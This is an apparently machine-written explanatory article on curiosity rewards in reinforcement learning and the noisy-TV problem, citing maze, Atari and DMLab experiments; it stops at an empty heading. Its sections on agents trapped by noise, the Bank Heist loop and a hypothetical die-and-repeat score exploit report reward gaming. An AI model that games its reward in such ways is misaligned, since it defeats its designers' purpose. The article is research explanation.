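# Noisy-TV failures and the gaming of curiosity rewards in reinforcement learning

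## What a curiosity reward is and why agents are given one

A curiosity reward, or intrinsic reward, is one that a learning program computes for itself from novelty, surprise or learning, regardless of its task. Researchers have used such rewards since 1990 to make programs explore, often successfully. But some of the programs have also stopped in front of random noise or lingered where the outcome depended on chance, and in one experiment a game of Pong went on so long that the software running it broke.

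### Learning when rewards are rare

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. At each step, it receives an observation, such as the picture on a game screen, and a rule called the policy turns the observation into an action. The environment responds with a new observation and a number, the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The algorithm counts all expected future rewards, usually with a discount that gives distant ones less weight. A reward that comes from the task, such as a game score, is called an extrinsic reward.

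An agent needs to receive some reward before it can start learning. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) put an agent in a virtual maze of nine rooms, with the goal in the room farthest from the start. The agent could step forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else. With only that reward, the agent never found the goal in any trial, so every action it tried earned 0 and the training algorithm had no basis for favoring one over another. When the researchers added a curiosity reward, the agent typically learned to reach the goal every time.

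Rewards like the one in the maze are called sparse. The standard example is the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards lie hundreds of steps apart even for a perfect player, as Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, point out. An engineer can fill the gaps by hand with smaller rewards along the way, but every new task then needs its own set. A curiosity reward fills them with something that is available everywhere. The agent receives the sum

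r = e + βi

where e is the extrinsic reward, i the curiosity reward and β a number that sets how much curiosity counts.

### Counting visits

The simplest curiosity reward comes from a tally. If the agent is now in a state for the nth time, it receives

i = 1/√n

so the first visit pays 1, the fourth 1/2 and the hundredth 1/10. There is a reason for the square root. The error of an average over n samples shrinks as 1/√n, so the bonus follows how uncertain the agent still is about what happens in that state. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, trace this form to a 2008 algorithm by Strehl and Littman, which counts pairs of a state and an action and comes with a mathematical bound on how far the agent can fall short of the best possible behaviour. A bonus that fades faster forfeits that kind of guarantee. Kolter and Ng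 proved in 2009 that no bonus bounded by a multiple of 1/n can secure it, because the agent explores too little.

Exact counts are of little use in a video game, since the agent rarely sees the same screen twice and nearly every count is 0 or 1. Bellemare and colleagues replaced them with pseudo-counts. They trained a density model, which gives each picture a probability based on the pictures seen so far, and compared that probability before (ρ) and after (ρ′) the model saw the picture once more. For a plain tally of N sightings among T pictures, ρ would be N/T and ρ′ would be (N + 1)/(T + 1). Solving for N gives

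N = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

A picture whose probability moves from 2/10 to 3/11 therefore has a pseudo-count of 2. Because the model generalises, a new picture that resembles earlier ones also gets a count above zero. An agent given a bonus based on this count learned within 50 million frames to get through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*. Most published agents at the time scored close to zero on the game.

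### Paying for prediction errors

*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, sets counts and related measures of diversity beside a second large family of exploration bonuses, which use prediction errors. These rely on a forward model, the part of the agent that predicts the next observation from the current one and the action taken. Write x for the current observation, a for the action, x′ for the next observation and φ(x′) for a list of numbers, the features, that summarises x′. The prediction-error reward is then

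r = −log p(φ(x′) | x, a)

where p is the probability that the forward model gave to what actually happened. The quantity is also known as surprisal. Suppose there are only a few possible outcomes and the logarithm is to base 2. An outcome that the model held to be certain pays nothing, one with an even chance pays 1, and one with a chance of 1 in 1,024 pays 10.

In practice Burda and colleagues let the forward model output a single guess, f(x, a), and treat the true features as scattered around that guess in a Gaussian bell curve of fixed variance σ². Taking the logarithm of the Gaussian gives

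r = ‖f(x, a) − φ(x′)‖² / 2σ² + constant

Neither σ nor the constant depends on what the agent does, so both can be dropped. The agent's reward is then the squared distance between the predicted and true values.

One step of training goes like this. The policy takes in the last four frames of the game and outputs an action, say a move to the right. The game returns a new frame. A feature network turns the new frame into 512 numbers, while the forward model, working only from the old frames and the action, produces its guess at those numbers. The squared distance between the two lists is the reward for the step. Two updates follow. One adjusts the forward model so that its guess would have been closer. The other adjusts the policy so that actions which led to large errors become more likely. (Burda and colleagues mostly ran 128 copies of the game side by side and collected 128 steps from each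 before updating. They also rescaled the rewards as they went, since the typical size of the error changes during training.)

The updates have opposing effects. When the agent repeats the move from the same spot, the forward model's error is smaller and the move earns less reward, so the policy gradually shifts toward places where the errors are still large. If everything in the environment is learnable, the agent exhausts the reward in one region after another and so explores the whole environment.

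That conclusion depends on prediction errors shrinking with experience, and some do not. More experience would remove epistemic uncertainty, such as uncertainty about what lies behind a door the agent has never opened. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance, like the fall of a fair coin, and no amount of experience removes it. Burda and colleagues' paper on random network distillation notes that prediction error can also arise because the forward model is too limited or lacks necessary information, or because training fails to find the best model available. Only the part of the error that comes from epistemic uncertainty is a useful guide to exploration.

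Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, prove an exact version of this for an ideal predictor that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

expected surprisal = information gain + aleatoric entropy

Information gain is how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs about which model of the world is true, and it shrinks toward zero as the agent learns. Aleatoric entropy is the unpredictability that would remain even if the agent knew the true model, so learning does not reduce it. The prediction-error reward increases with both, which causes the failure that researchers call the noisy TV.

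### Pixels, random features and inverse dynamics

The most obvious summary of a frame is the frame itself, so that φ(x) = x and the forward model predicts pixels. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) illustrate the problem with an imagined agent that watches leaves move in a breeze. No practical model can predict where each leaf will be a moment later, so the pixel error stays high and the agent keeps earning reward for watching leaves that don't affect it. Even in a simple game, small irrelevant details can account for most of the pixel error.

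Pathak and colleagues therefore measured the error in features that reflect what the agent does. They trained the feature network on an inverse-dynamics task, in which a second network uses the features of two successive observations to predict the action the agent took between them. The position of the agent's body helps with this prediction but the leaves do not, so training does not push the feature network to encode leaves. The forward model then predicts these features instead of pixels. The researchers also wanted the features to cover things that the agent cannot control but that can affect it, such as a car driven by someone else. The inverse-dynamics task does not guarantee this, which Burda and colleagues consider a possible weakness of the method.

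Random features need no training at all. The researcher fills a feature network with random weights and freezes it. Some information gets lost, but the forward model has a target that never moves. Burda and colleagues judged feature spaces by whether they are compact (few numbers, with irrelevant matter filtered out), sufficient (nothing important missing) and stable (unchanging during training):

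| Features | Compact | Sufficient | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | No | Yes | Yes |
| Random features | Maybe | Maybe | Yes |
| Inverse-dynamics features | Yes | Maybe | No |

Because no type of feature was clearly best in theory, the researchers tested each one. Pixels did badly in every environment. Inverse-dynamics features beat random ones in only 55% of Atari games. The difference was clearer in *Super Mario Bros.*, where the researchers moved agents from the first level to new ones. Both kinds of features helped on a level with the same daytime colours, but only inverse-dynamics features helped on a level set at night. Random features are still in use. *Information-Based Exploration via Random Features for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses them to build an information-gain bonus that needs no backpropagation, the usual method of training neural networks.

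### From 1990 to the 54 environments

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the prediction-error reward in 1990, before deep networks made it practical, and again in *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (1991). The controller would receive reward whenever the world model's prediction was wrong. As the model improved, the reward would fade and the controller would turn to parts of the environment that it could not yet predict. This assumes that a predictor improves wherever its error is high, which Schmidhuber called optimistic in *Self-Motivated Development Through Rewards for Predictor Errors / Improvements* (2005). He had already abandoned the assumption in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991), which warned that in an environment with randomness the controller would fixate on whatever is inherently unpredictable, and proposed rewarding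 improvement in the predictions instead of error.

In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), Schmidhuber argued for building in curiosity to save computation. A sufficiently general learner could discover for itself that exploration is useful, but this might take an enormous amount of computation when external rewards are very rare. He added that he had not accounted for the possibility that curiosity might "kill the cat". Both of his early curiosity rewards are still used for comparison, for instance in *Curiosity-Critic* (2026).

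*Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (Stadie, 2015) used neural networks to bring prediction-error bonuses to Atari games. Two years later, Pathak and colleagues used inverse-dynamics features and tested them in a 3D world from the game *Doom*, where the only reward was for finding a vest. Starting 270 steps away, the curious agent always reached the vest and the agent without curiosity never did. From 350 steps away, the curious agent reached a perfect score in 66% of runs, while the agent without curiosity and one rewarded for errors in predicting pixels failed every time. Each method had only three runs. In *Super Mario Bros.*, a curious agent with no reward from the game crossed more than 30% of the first level and learned to kill or dodge enemies. It could not get past a pit at 38%, which takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to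 clear.

The 2018 study by Burda and colleagues tested this in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, *Super Mario Bros.*, two-player Pong, two robot simulations and two mazes. In the main experiments, prediction error was the agents' only reward. The researchers hid the signal that a game was over, because it reveals information about the task. In *Breakout*, for example, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, a reward of 1 for every step survived is enough to produce a high score. They used the game score only to measure the result. Agents with inverse-dynamics features outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games, and agents with random features did so in 70%. In the paper's appendix, which covers most of the training run, the figures are 71% and 67%. With 2,048 copies of *Super Mario Bros.* running in parallel, the agent discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated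 bosses. A simulated ant robot developed something like a walk.

An agent that never sees the score has no direct reason to raise it. Burda and colleagues suggest that curious agents can still score well because game designers place new things along the path to success to guide players. In *Breakout*, for example, each run of hits leaves a more complicated pattern of bricks, which is harder to predict and so earns more curiosity reward. Losing the last life brings back the full wall, which the agent has seen many times and can predict well. Both the score and the curiosity reward therefore favor hitting bricks and staying alive. The researchers offer this as a likely explanation and did not test it, but it fits exceptions such as *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, where the curious agent could do worse than random play. If the explanation is right, the success is partly due to the designers, and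 there is less reason to expect it in environments that were not designed for players.

Random play is also a weak baseline. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) used a stronger one. They tested several curiosity rewards, each added to the game score, and trained every agent with the same learning algorithm for 200 million frames. The curiosity rewards helped in *Montezuma's Revenge*. In five of six games considered hard to explore, they did no better than an agent that explores only by taking an occasional random action, and in easier games they tended to lower the score. Some of the progress credited to curiosity seems to have come from better learning algorithms.

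Researchers have continued to use curiosity rewards since that result. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) applies count-style bonuses to training language models. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) include count and surprisal rewards among the test cases for a general theory of exploration.

The subject also matters outside engineering, because some people have proposed curiosity as a safe value for a very powerful AI. The agents in these experiments are tiny by comparison and mostly act in games and mazes. But their designers had to write curiosity as a formula, and the experiments show what an agent does when it pursues that formula as far as it can.

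## How random noise captures a curious agent

Where the next observation depends on chance, the forward model stops improving while it is still often wrong, and the agent can collect reward there indefinitely. The name "noisy TV" comes from a thought experiment in which a curious agent finds a television showing static. The agent cannot predict the next picture however long it watches, and it learns nothing about the rest of the world from the pictures. Most experiments measuring the problem date from 2018 or later.

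### What learning cannot remove

Take one feature of the next observation, such as the brightness of a spot on the screen, and hold the situation and the action fixed. Let y be the value that the feature turns out to have. If chance plays a part, y varies from one occasion to the next around an average m. The forward model's guess f varies as well, because it depends on which experiences the model happened to train on. Let f̄ be the average guess over all the training histories the model could have had. The error is then a sum of three differences:

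y − f = (y − m) + (m − f̄) + (f̄ − f)

Now square both sides and take the average, written E. Both y − m and f̄ − f average to zero, and a fresh piece of chance has nothing to do with past training, so the cross terms vanish. What remains is

E(y − f)² = E(y − m)² + (m − f̄)² + E(f − f̄)²

or noise plus squared bias plus variance.

Variance is the scatter in the model's predictions that comes from training on only a sample of the possible experiences, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Bias is the model's average error over all such samples, and it also disappears if the model is flexible enough and trains for long enough. The noise term does not depend on the model f, so training cannot change it. An agent rewarded with the squared error is therefore eventually rewarded only for noise.

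A forward model that outputs probabilities has the same problem. Suppose outcome i has the true probability pᵢ and the model gives it the probability qᵢ. The average reward is then

−Σ pᵢ log qᵢ = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ + Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The sum with pᵢ/qᵢ measures how far the model is from the truth, and it falls to zero when the model is perfect. The other sum, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, is the entropy of the transition, and it remains even then. Burda and colleagues concluded in an August 2018 study that an agent with a perfect model will seek out the transitions with the highest entropy. With logarithms to base 2, a fair coin gives such an agent a reward of 1 per toss, a die about 2.6 per throw, and a TV that jumps to one of 30 channels at random about 4.9 per jump.

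A TV can capture a curious agent even when the agent has seen all the pictures before. *Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning* (Savinov and Lillicrap, 2018) describes a TV with a limited number of channels and a remote control that switches to a random one. After a while none of the shows is new, but the agent still cannot predict which one will come next, so every press of the remote still earns a reward.

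The effect appears even without an agent. In *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022) trained a network on pairs of handwritten digits. If the first picture was a 0, the second was the same picture, and if the first was a 1, the second was a random digit from 2 to 9. The network could learn to copy a 0, but after a 1 its squared error stayed much larger, because the best guess is an average of all the digits that might follow. An agent rewarded for this error would keep going back to the 1s.

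### A corridor and a coin

A small example shows how the two kinds of error compete. Suppose that an agent can spend each step either in a corridor that it doesn't know yet or in front of a screen that turns black or white at random, like a coin flip. The first visit to the corridor earns a reward of 1. Each further visit earns a tenth less than the one before, as the forward model learns what the corridor looks like. However often the agent returns, the corridor cannot yield more than

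1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10

Suppose a screen shows black (0) or white (1) at random, with equal probability. The best guess is 1/2, which is wrong by 1/2 every time. Even a model that has learned everything it can about the screen therefore has a squared error of 0.25, which the agent earns as reward on every step.

At first the corridor is four times as rewarding as the screen. But the fourteenth visit earns only 0.254, about as much as the screen, and the fifteenth earns 0.229. From then on, each step in the corridor earns the agent less than a step at the screen would. After 40 steps, an agent that went straight to the screen would have collected 10, and one that stayed in the corridor would have 9.85. After 1,000 steps, the totals would be 250 and 10.

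The best plan is to visit the corridor fourteen times and then stay at the screen, so a curious agent may explore quite well for a while before it gets stuck. A new corridor could draw the agent away again only if it is close. Fourteen visits to a new corridor earn 7.71 in total, which is 4.21 more than fourteen steps at the screen. If the way there leads through places that the agent already knows, each step of the walk earns nothing, while a step at the screen would earn 0.25, so a corridor seventeen or more steps away is not worth the walk. This matters because researchers use curiosity rewards mainly for tasks in which the goal is far away.

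Discounting future rewards doesn't make the corridor more rewarding than the screen unless the discount is steep. In their work on random network distillation, Burda and colleagues discounted curiosity rewards by 1% per step. At that rate, staying at the screen forever has a discounted value of 25, compared with about 9.2 for the corridor.

### Traps in a world without chance

Chance is only one of four sources of prediction error that Burda and colleagues list in the same paper:

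| Source of error | When the error is high | What more experience does |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of training data | The model has seen few similar cases | Removes the error |
| Stochasticity | The outcome depends on chance | Nothing |
| Model misspecification | The model lacks necessary information or is too simple | Nothing, unless the model changes |
| Learning dynamics | Training fails to find the best version of the model | May or may not help |

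Model misspecification means that a curious agent can get stuck even in a fully deterministic world, and it can do so in two ways.

Hidden information can keep a curiosity reward from fading. The forward model in the August 2018 study received the last four frames as input. If a lamp switches on or off exactly every ten steps, each change stays visible in those frames for three steps, and the model can learn that no other change will follow immediately. For the remaining seven steps, all four frames look alike and don't show how long ago the lamp last changed. One of these seven steps leads to a change, so the best prediction is a 1/7 chance, with an average squared error of 1/7 × 6/7, or about 0.12. The lamp is perfectly regular, but it keeps yielding a reward because four frames are too few to reveal its timing.

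The other cause of leftover error is a model that is too weak. For example, a lamp might light up exactly when one of two switches is up and the other is down. A model that can only add up a separate effect for each switch cannot represent this rule. If all four positions of the switches are equally common, the best it can do is guess 1/2 every time, which gives a squared error of 0.25, the same as for a fair coin flip. In the decomposition this error is bias rather than noise, but the agent gets the same reward.

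In *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018) tested the curiosity method of Pathak and colleagues, with its inverse-dynamics features, in DMLab, a simulator that generates a new 3D maze for each episode. The agent had two minutes per episode and earned 10 points each time it reached a goal. Its standard set of nine actions included firing a laser-like gadget, which is useless for this task. When the goal was hard to reach, the curious agent learned to fire at the walls until it ran out of ammunition. Savinov and Lillicrap note that the effect of a shot on a wall should be predictable in theory, but predicting it apparently takes more physics than the agent's model can learn.

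The researchers then removed the points for reaching the goal and measured how much of the maze the agents covered. The curious agent scored 72, while an agent with no reward, and so nothing to learn from, scored 191. The curious agent's coverage rose early in training and then declined, much as the corridor and coin examples would suggest. Removing the gadget changed little, with the curious agent scoring 87 and the agent with no reward scoring 217. From the videos, the researchers suspect that the curious agent now stayed close to walls with varied textures, where a small movement changes the view the most. If they are right, it had switched to the next-best source of prediction error.

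### Noise with and without a remote control

Noise can trap an agent only if the agent's choices affect how much noise it encounters. If it encountered the same amount whatever it did, every step would earn the same extra reward, and no action would gain an advantage from the noise.

Passive noise continues whatever the agent does, like leaves in a breeze or a TV that is always on. It is usually stronger in some places than in others, and the agent can go where it is strongest. An experiment in *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) shows how completely such noise can capture an agent. The world was a grid of 30 × 30 cells, and each cell showed the agent a pattern of 200 black or white pixels. Each cell in the left half had its own fixed pattern, while cells in the right half showed new random pixels on every visit. The agent started on the noisy side of the border and took 35,000 steps, and the experimenters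 measured how well its model could predict the patterns in the left half.

With prediction error as its reward, the agent stopped visiting the left half within the first few thousand steps. Its final error there averaged 7.114 over five runs, against 2.348 for an agent that moved at random. The experiment measured error as Euclidean distance, so predicting 1/2 for each of the 200 pixels gives an error of √200 × 0.5, or about 7.07. The curious agent's model therefore predicted the left half no better than this constant guess. Random movement was a strong competitor because the grid has no walls, but the curious agent still ended up with a worse model of the learnable half than it would have had without curiosity.

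Passive noise can also be less obvious than static. In *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025), agents that explored with a learned world model fixated on walls that moved at random.

Action-dependent noise is noise that the agent can switch on by its own actions, as with the remote control. It is a more serious problem for two reasons. First, the reward immediately follows a single action, which is the easiest kind of connection to learn by reinforcement, whereas reaching a new part of a maze may take a long sequence of correct moves. Second, inverse-dynamics features fail to filter out this noise, because they keep whatever helps identify which action the agent took. If a button changes the picture on a TV, a changed picture is good evidence that the agent pressed the button, so training favors features that encode the screen.

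### Televisions in mazes

In their August 2018 study, Burda and colleagues put the thought experiment into practice. They had already built a nine-room maze with a distant goal in the Unity game engine. They added a TV to it and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. They tested both random and inverse-dynamics features, with and without the TV.

The TV slowed learning drastically, though some of the agents eventually reached the goal consistently if they trained for long enough. Harri Edwards, one of the researchers, told the news site Quartz that the agent sometimes left the TV, but only when its surroundings seemed more interesting than whatever might be on next. This fits the corridor example, where the agent leaves the screen for something new if it is close enough. The reward at the goal probably helped too. Once an agent has reached the goal a few times,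 the reward gives it a reason to leave the TV that, unlike curiosity, does not fade as the maze becomes familiar.

Savinov and colleagues ran a larger set of tests in DMLab. Their TV filled the lower right quarter of the agent's view at all times, wherever the agent went. In three versions, the agent had an additional action that replaced the picture with a random one from a set of 3, 10 or 30 photographs of animals. In a fourth version, the TV showed static that changed at every step, and in a fifth, the static changed only when the agent used the additional action. The table gives the average points per episode over 30 training runs, for an agent without curiosity and for one with the method of Pathak and colleagues.

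| Task | Agent | No TV | 3 images | 10 images | 30 images | Constant static | Static on demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal may be in the starting room | Without curiosity | 27.0 | 11.5 | 10.9 | 8.5 | 11.6 | 9.8 |
| | Curious | 23.8 | 10.0 | 10.5 | 6.9 | 7.7 | 7.6 |
| Goal never in the starting room | Without curiosity | 8.6 | 6.5 | 8.3 | 6.3 | 8.7 | 6.1 |
| | Curious | 11.2 | 3.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 5.7 |

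In the easier task, both agents' scores fell by more than half with every kind of TV. An agent without curiosity gets no reward from a TV, so its losses must have some other cause. The changing picture probably made it harder for the agent to learn from its observations, and most versions included a useless action that could waste steps. Not all of the curious agent's loss should therefore be attributed to the noisy-TV problem.

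The harder task gives better evidence. Without a TV, curiosity raised the average from 8.6 to 11.2. With each of the five TVs, the curious agent did worse than the one without curiosity. That consistency matters because the runs varied a lot, with a standard deviation of about 4 points for both agents when there was no TV.

Two results don't fit the simple theory. First, constant static was present everywhere regardless of what the agent did, so it should have favored no action over any other, and inverse-dynamics features should have filtered it out. Yet it cut the curious agent's score from 11.2 to 6.0, while the agent without curiosity stayed at about the same score, 8.7. Perhaps the features let some static through, and a large random component in the reward makes the small learnable differences hard to detect. Second, adding more images did not steadily lower the score. With a perfect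 predictor, a random choice among 30 images would produce about three times as much curiosity reward as one among 3, but in the harder task the curious agent scored slightly higher with 30. Entropy determines the reward under a perfect model, and these agents were still learning.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues measured exploration directly by counting how many different states agents visited in MiniGrid, a set of simple worlds made of square tiles. The worlds they used had four or six rooms joined by doors, and the agent saw the tiles around it as a small array of numbers. The researchers turned a standard action called "done", which has no use in this task, into the remote control. The agent could choose it anywhere, and whenever it did, random numbers replaced about half of the next observation and nothing else happened. The researchers trained five agents of each type, each in its own arrangement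 of rooms.

Without the TV, an agent with a prediction-error reward visited more states than one with no curiosity reward. With the TV, it visited far fewer. According to the paper, only its own method, which subtracts an estimate of the noise from the reward, and a method based on several models could still explore well. The same researchers added a TV action to *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders*, which replaced the next frame with random photographs. Curiosity was the agents' only reward. Agents that predicted pixels did badly with the TV. So did those with inverse-dynamics features, as one would expect if the noise depends on an action.

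A noisy TV can also waste an agent's time without ruining the task. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) compares two agents in a grid of rooms, one of which contains a noisy TV. One agent only learned to reach a given goal. The other also had a curiosity reward from random network distillation, which measures how well a network imitates a second, fixed network on the current observation. The curious agent spent roughly two to four times as much of each episode in the TV room as the goal-only agent, and kept doing so after it had found the goal. The TV lowered the curious agent's success rate by only about 11%, compared with 8% for the goal-only agent. Success rates alone can understate the problem because they don't measure the time lost.

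### Two rooms in *Montezuma's Revenge*

Researchers had added the noise deliberately in all the tests with a TV, but in October 2018 Burda and colleagues came across an unintended trap. They were comparing random network distillation with the older prediction-error reward on six Atari games that are hard to explore. To make the comparison fair, they changed only what the network had to predict. The older method predicted random features of the next frame from the current frame and the action. Both agents also received the game score.

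In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent with the forward model ended up moving back and forth between two rooms because of a setting called sticky actions. With a probability of 0.25, the game ignores the agent's latest choice and repeats its previous action. Researchers use this setting to stop agents from memorising a sequence of moves that works. But the forward model receives only the action the agent chose, so it cannot predict whether the game will carry it out.

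In the middle of a room, a repeated action hardly matters because it shifts the character by only a few pixels, and the next frame looks much the same. At the edge of a room, it determines whether the next frame shows this room or the next one. Let D be the distance between the features of those two frames, and suppose that the crossing fails one time in four. The best guess lies between the two, and its expected squared error is 0.25 × 0.75 × D², or about 0.19D². D is large because the whole picture changes between rooms. The agent could collect this error as reward again and again by walking back and forth.

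An agent rewarded for prediction error can be trapped by randomness it does not control if its choices affect the size of the resulting error. Mavor-Parker and colleagues argue that an agent cannot trap itself this way with sticky actions, because their randomness is independent of the policy. The random draw is indeed equally likely to interfere anywhere in the game, but the resulting error depends on where the agent is standing, and the agent in *Montezuma's Revenge* had learned to stand where the error was large.

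The damage was severe in some games and absent in others. These are the final average scores:

| Game | Forward-model error | Random network distillation | No curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 400 | 8,152 | 2,497 |
| *Private Eye* | 33 | 8,666 | 105 |
| *Pitfall!* | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| *Solaris* | 3,246 | 3,282 | 3,387 |
| *Gravitar* | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,426 |
| *Venture* | 1,712 | 1,859 | 0 |

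The scores appear to come from recurrent policies, networks that carry a memory from one step to the next. The paper describes them this way when it introduces the results and in the caption of the matching graph. One sentence says the graph compares convolutional policies, which have no such memory, but this looks like a slip, since the paper plots those separately. Either way, the methods shared one type of policy network, so a difference in memory does not explain the gap between 400 and 8,152.

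In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent without curiosity scored six times as much as the one with the forward model, so the curiosity reward hurt performance there. The researchers saw similar behaviour in *Private Eye* and *Pitfall!*, though in *Pitfall!* no method earned any points that could be lost. *Venture* also had sticky actions, but there the forward-model reward worked nearly as well as random network distillation, while the agent without curiosity scored nothing. Randomness in the controls evidently isn't enough to cause a trap. The agent must also be able to return easily to a place where a small random difference changes a large part of what it sees.

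### Why the August study missed it

Two months earlier, the August 2018 study had reported no such effect in any of its games, and Burda and colleagues gave this as their reason for building the maze with the TV. Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards led both papers, which used very similar forward models.

The likely explanation is in the appendices. In August, the software repeated each of the agent's actions exactly four times, and the set-up description does not mention sticky actions. Without them, an Atari game is almost completely deterministic, so a step across the edge of a room always leads to the next room. The forward model learns this, and the reward for crossing fades. In October, the same step sometimes failed at random.

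The scores are consistent with this. As a side test, the August study trained agents on *Montezuma's Revenge* with both the game score and a forward-model reward. They averaged about 2,505 points after 100 million frames, against 1,783 for agents without curiosity, and one run explored ten rooms. The October agent trained for nearly 2 billion frames and finished with 400 points. But the two experiments differ in other ways, including the weight of the curiosity reward, which was a hundredth of the game score's weight in August and half of it in October. A small curiosity reward is less likely to keep an agent in one place when it could earn points elsewhere. Settling the question would require rerunning the October agent without sticky actions, and neither paper reports such a test.

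Games can contain their own traps. Mavor-Parker and colleagues spotted one in gameplay videos from earlier work on inverse-dynamics curiosity. In the Atari game *Bank Heist*, the player drives a car through a maze, robs banks and drops dynamite to get rid of the police. Each time the car leaves the maze at the side of the screen and comes back in, the banks appear in new places. The curious agent in the video drives in and out of the maze endlessly, dropping dynamite as it goes. It cannot predict where the banks will be or when the dynamite will explode.

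When the researchers trained such an agent themselves, it first explored the maze and then fell into the same loop. Most of the other curiosity methods they tried avoided the loop but didn't explore especially well. An Atari game computes each frame from its own memory and the player's inputs, so the new positions of the banks probably depend on information hidden from the agent rather than on chance. The August study judged its Atari agents mainly by their scores, and we can't tell from a low score whether an agent is stuck in a loop or just plays badly.

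## Broken emulators, dangerous play and other odd behaviour without a noise source

Curious agents have also behaved strangely in games to which nobody had added a random screen. Some of this behaviour looks like reward gaming, which means earning a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. A low game score is not enough to show reward gaming, because an agent rewarded only for curiosity gets no reward for its score. Its designers want it to keep finding things it has not yet learned, and an agent that does so is behaving as intended even if it loses the game.

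### A rally that outlasted the game

In ordinary Atari Pong, the agent plays against an opponent whose strategy is programmed into the game. In their August 2018 study, Burda and colleagues wondered how much of their agents' skill depended on such fixed opponents, so they had a single curiosity-driven network control both paddles. The network had shared early layers and a separate output for each paddle. The score was uninformative because every point won by one side was lost by the other, so the researchers tracked episode length instead.

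The rallies kept getting longer during training until they reached a limit of the emulator, the software that imitates the old game console. After a certain number of steps, the emulator began cycling randomly through background colours and stopped responding to the agent's actions. Episode length jumped at that point, and the policy collapsed.

The agent was rewarded for errors in predicting the next frame, and a rally probably kept those errors high. The ball's angle depends on where it hits the paddle, so a small difference in timing can change its path. A missed ball only leads to another serve, which is common in the forward model's training data. Two other results from the study fit this account. Against the built-in opponent, the agent's games kept getting longer while its score levelled off, so the researchers concluded that it was maximising bounces rather than points. In a robot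 simulation with one paddle and two balls, a curious agent also learned to intercept and strike the balls, although it received no reward specifically for doing so.

Nothing suggests that the Pong agent was trying to reach the breakdown. It first saw the flashing colours only after its rallies had grown very long, and any agent that kept the ball in play for long enough would have reached them. The breakdown was also too distant to attract the agent much at the start of a game. If the agent discounted future rewards by 1% per step, a reward 1,000 steps away would count for about 1/23,000 of its value.

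The study does not report how the reward changed after the first breakdown, so what happened next is less clear. The agent saw the game in shades of grey, so the changing colours would have looked like random changes in brightness, much like TV static. They could have kept producing a curiosity reward and made the agent more likely to return.

The cycling colours in Pong may have been a feature of the original game rather than a fault. *Atari Attracts*, an article in the magazine Page 6, describes a screen saver on Atari's home computers called attract mode, which rotated the colours after about nine minutes without a key press. It could start in the middle of a game if the player used only a joystick or paddle. Pong ran on a different machine, the Atari 2600 console, as part of a cartridge called *Video Olympics*. But Nukey Shay (2005) posted some of that cartridge's code on the AtariAge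 forum, and one step in the colour routine has the comment "add attract mode". However, a screen saver would not obviously explain why the paddles stopped responding.

Whatever the cause, the breakdown was a harmless side effect of long rallies. The researchers counted the rallies as a success because the agent had learned to play Pong without a teacher.

### Death as a return to the start

The agents in the August study also received no signal that a game had ended. Normally, the training algorithm receives this signal and counts no rewards after it, so dying is worth exactly zero. A squared prediction error is never negative, so staying alive is then worth at least as much as dying, even when the agent has nothing left to learn. In *Breakout* and many other games, an agent can score well mostly by staying alive. If the rewards were negative, the same signal would lead the agent to end the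 game as quickly as possible. In both cases, the experiment could not show what curiosity does alone, because the agent would also be learning from the signal.

Without the signal, the algorithm keeps adding up rewards across the end of one game and the start of the next. Death becomes an ordinary event, which Burda and colleagues describe as "to be avoided only if it is boring". It usually is boring, because it returns the agent to the beginning of the game, which the agent already knows well. Their agents did avoid dying.

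Removing the signal also makes an agent bolder. Suppose that a safe path promises 50 units of future curiosity reward. A difficult jump has a one-in-five chance of reaching a room that promises 200, and otherwise the game ends. If the end of the game is worth zero, the jump is worth

0.2 × 200 = 40

and the agent takes the safe path. If a failed jump leads back to a start from which the agent can still expect 30, the jump is worth

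0.2 × 200 + 0.8 × 30 = 64

and the agent jumps.

In October 2018, Burda and colleagues compared the two arrangements in *Montezuma's Revenge*, using agents whose only reward came from random network distillation. The agents found more rooms when their curiosity rewards carried over from one game to the next, and one reached 21. Adding the game score as a second reward reduced the difference.

The researchers did not let the score carry over in the same way, because an agent could then game the reward by collecting some points near the start, dying on purpose and repeating this forever. They therefore trained the network to make two separate estimates of future reward, one for the score, which stopped at the end of a game, and one for curiosity, which did not.

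### Skulls and laser gates

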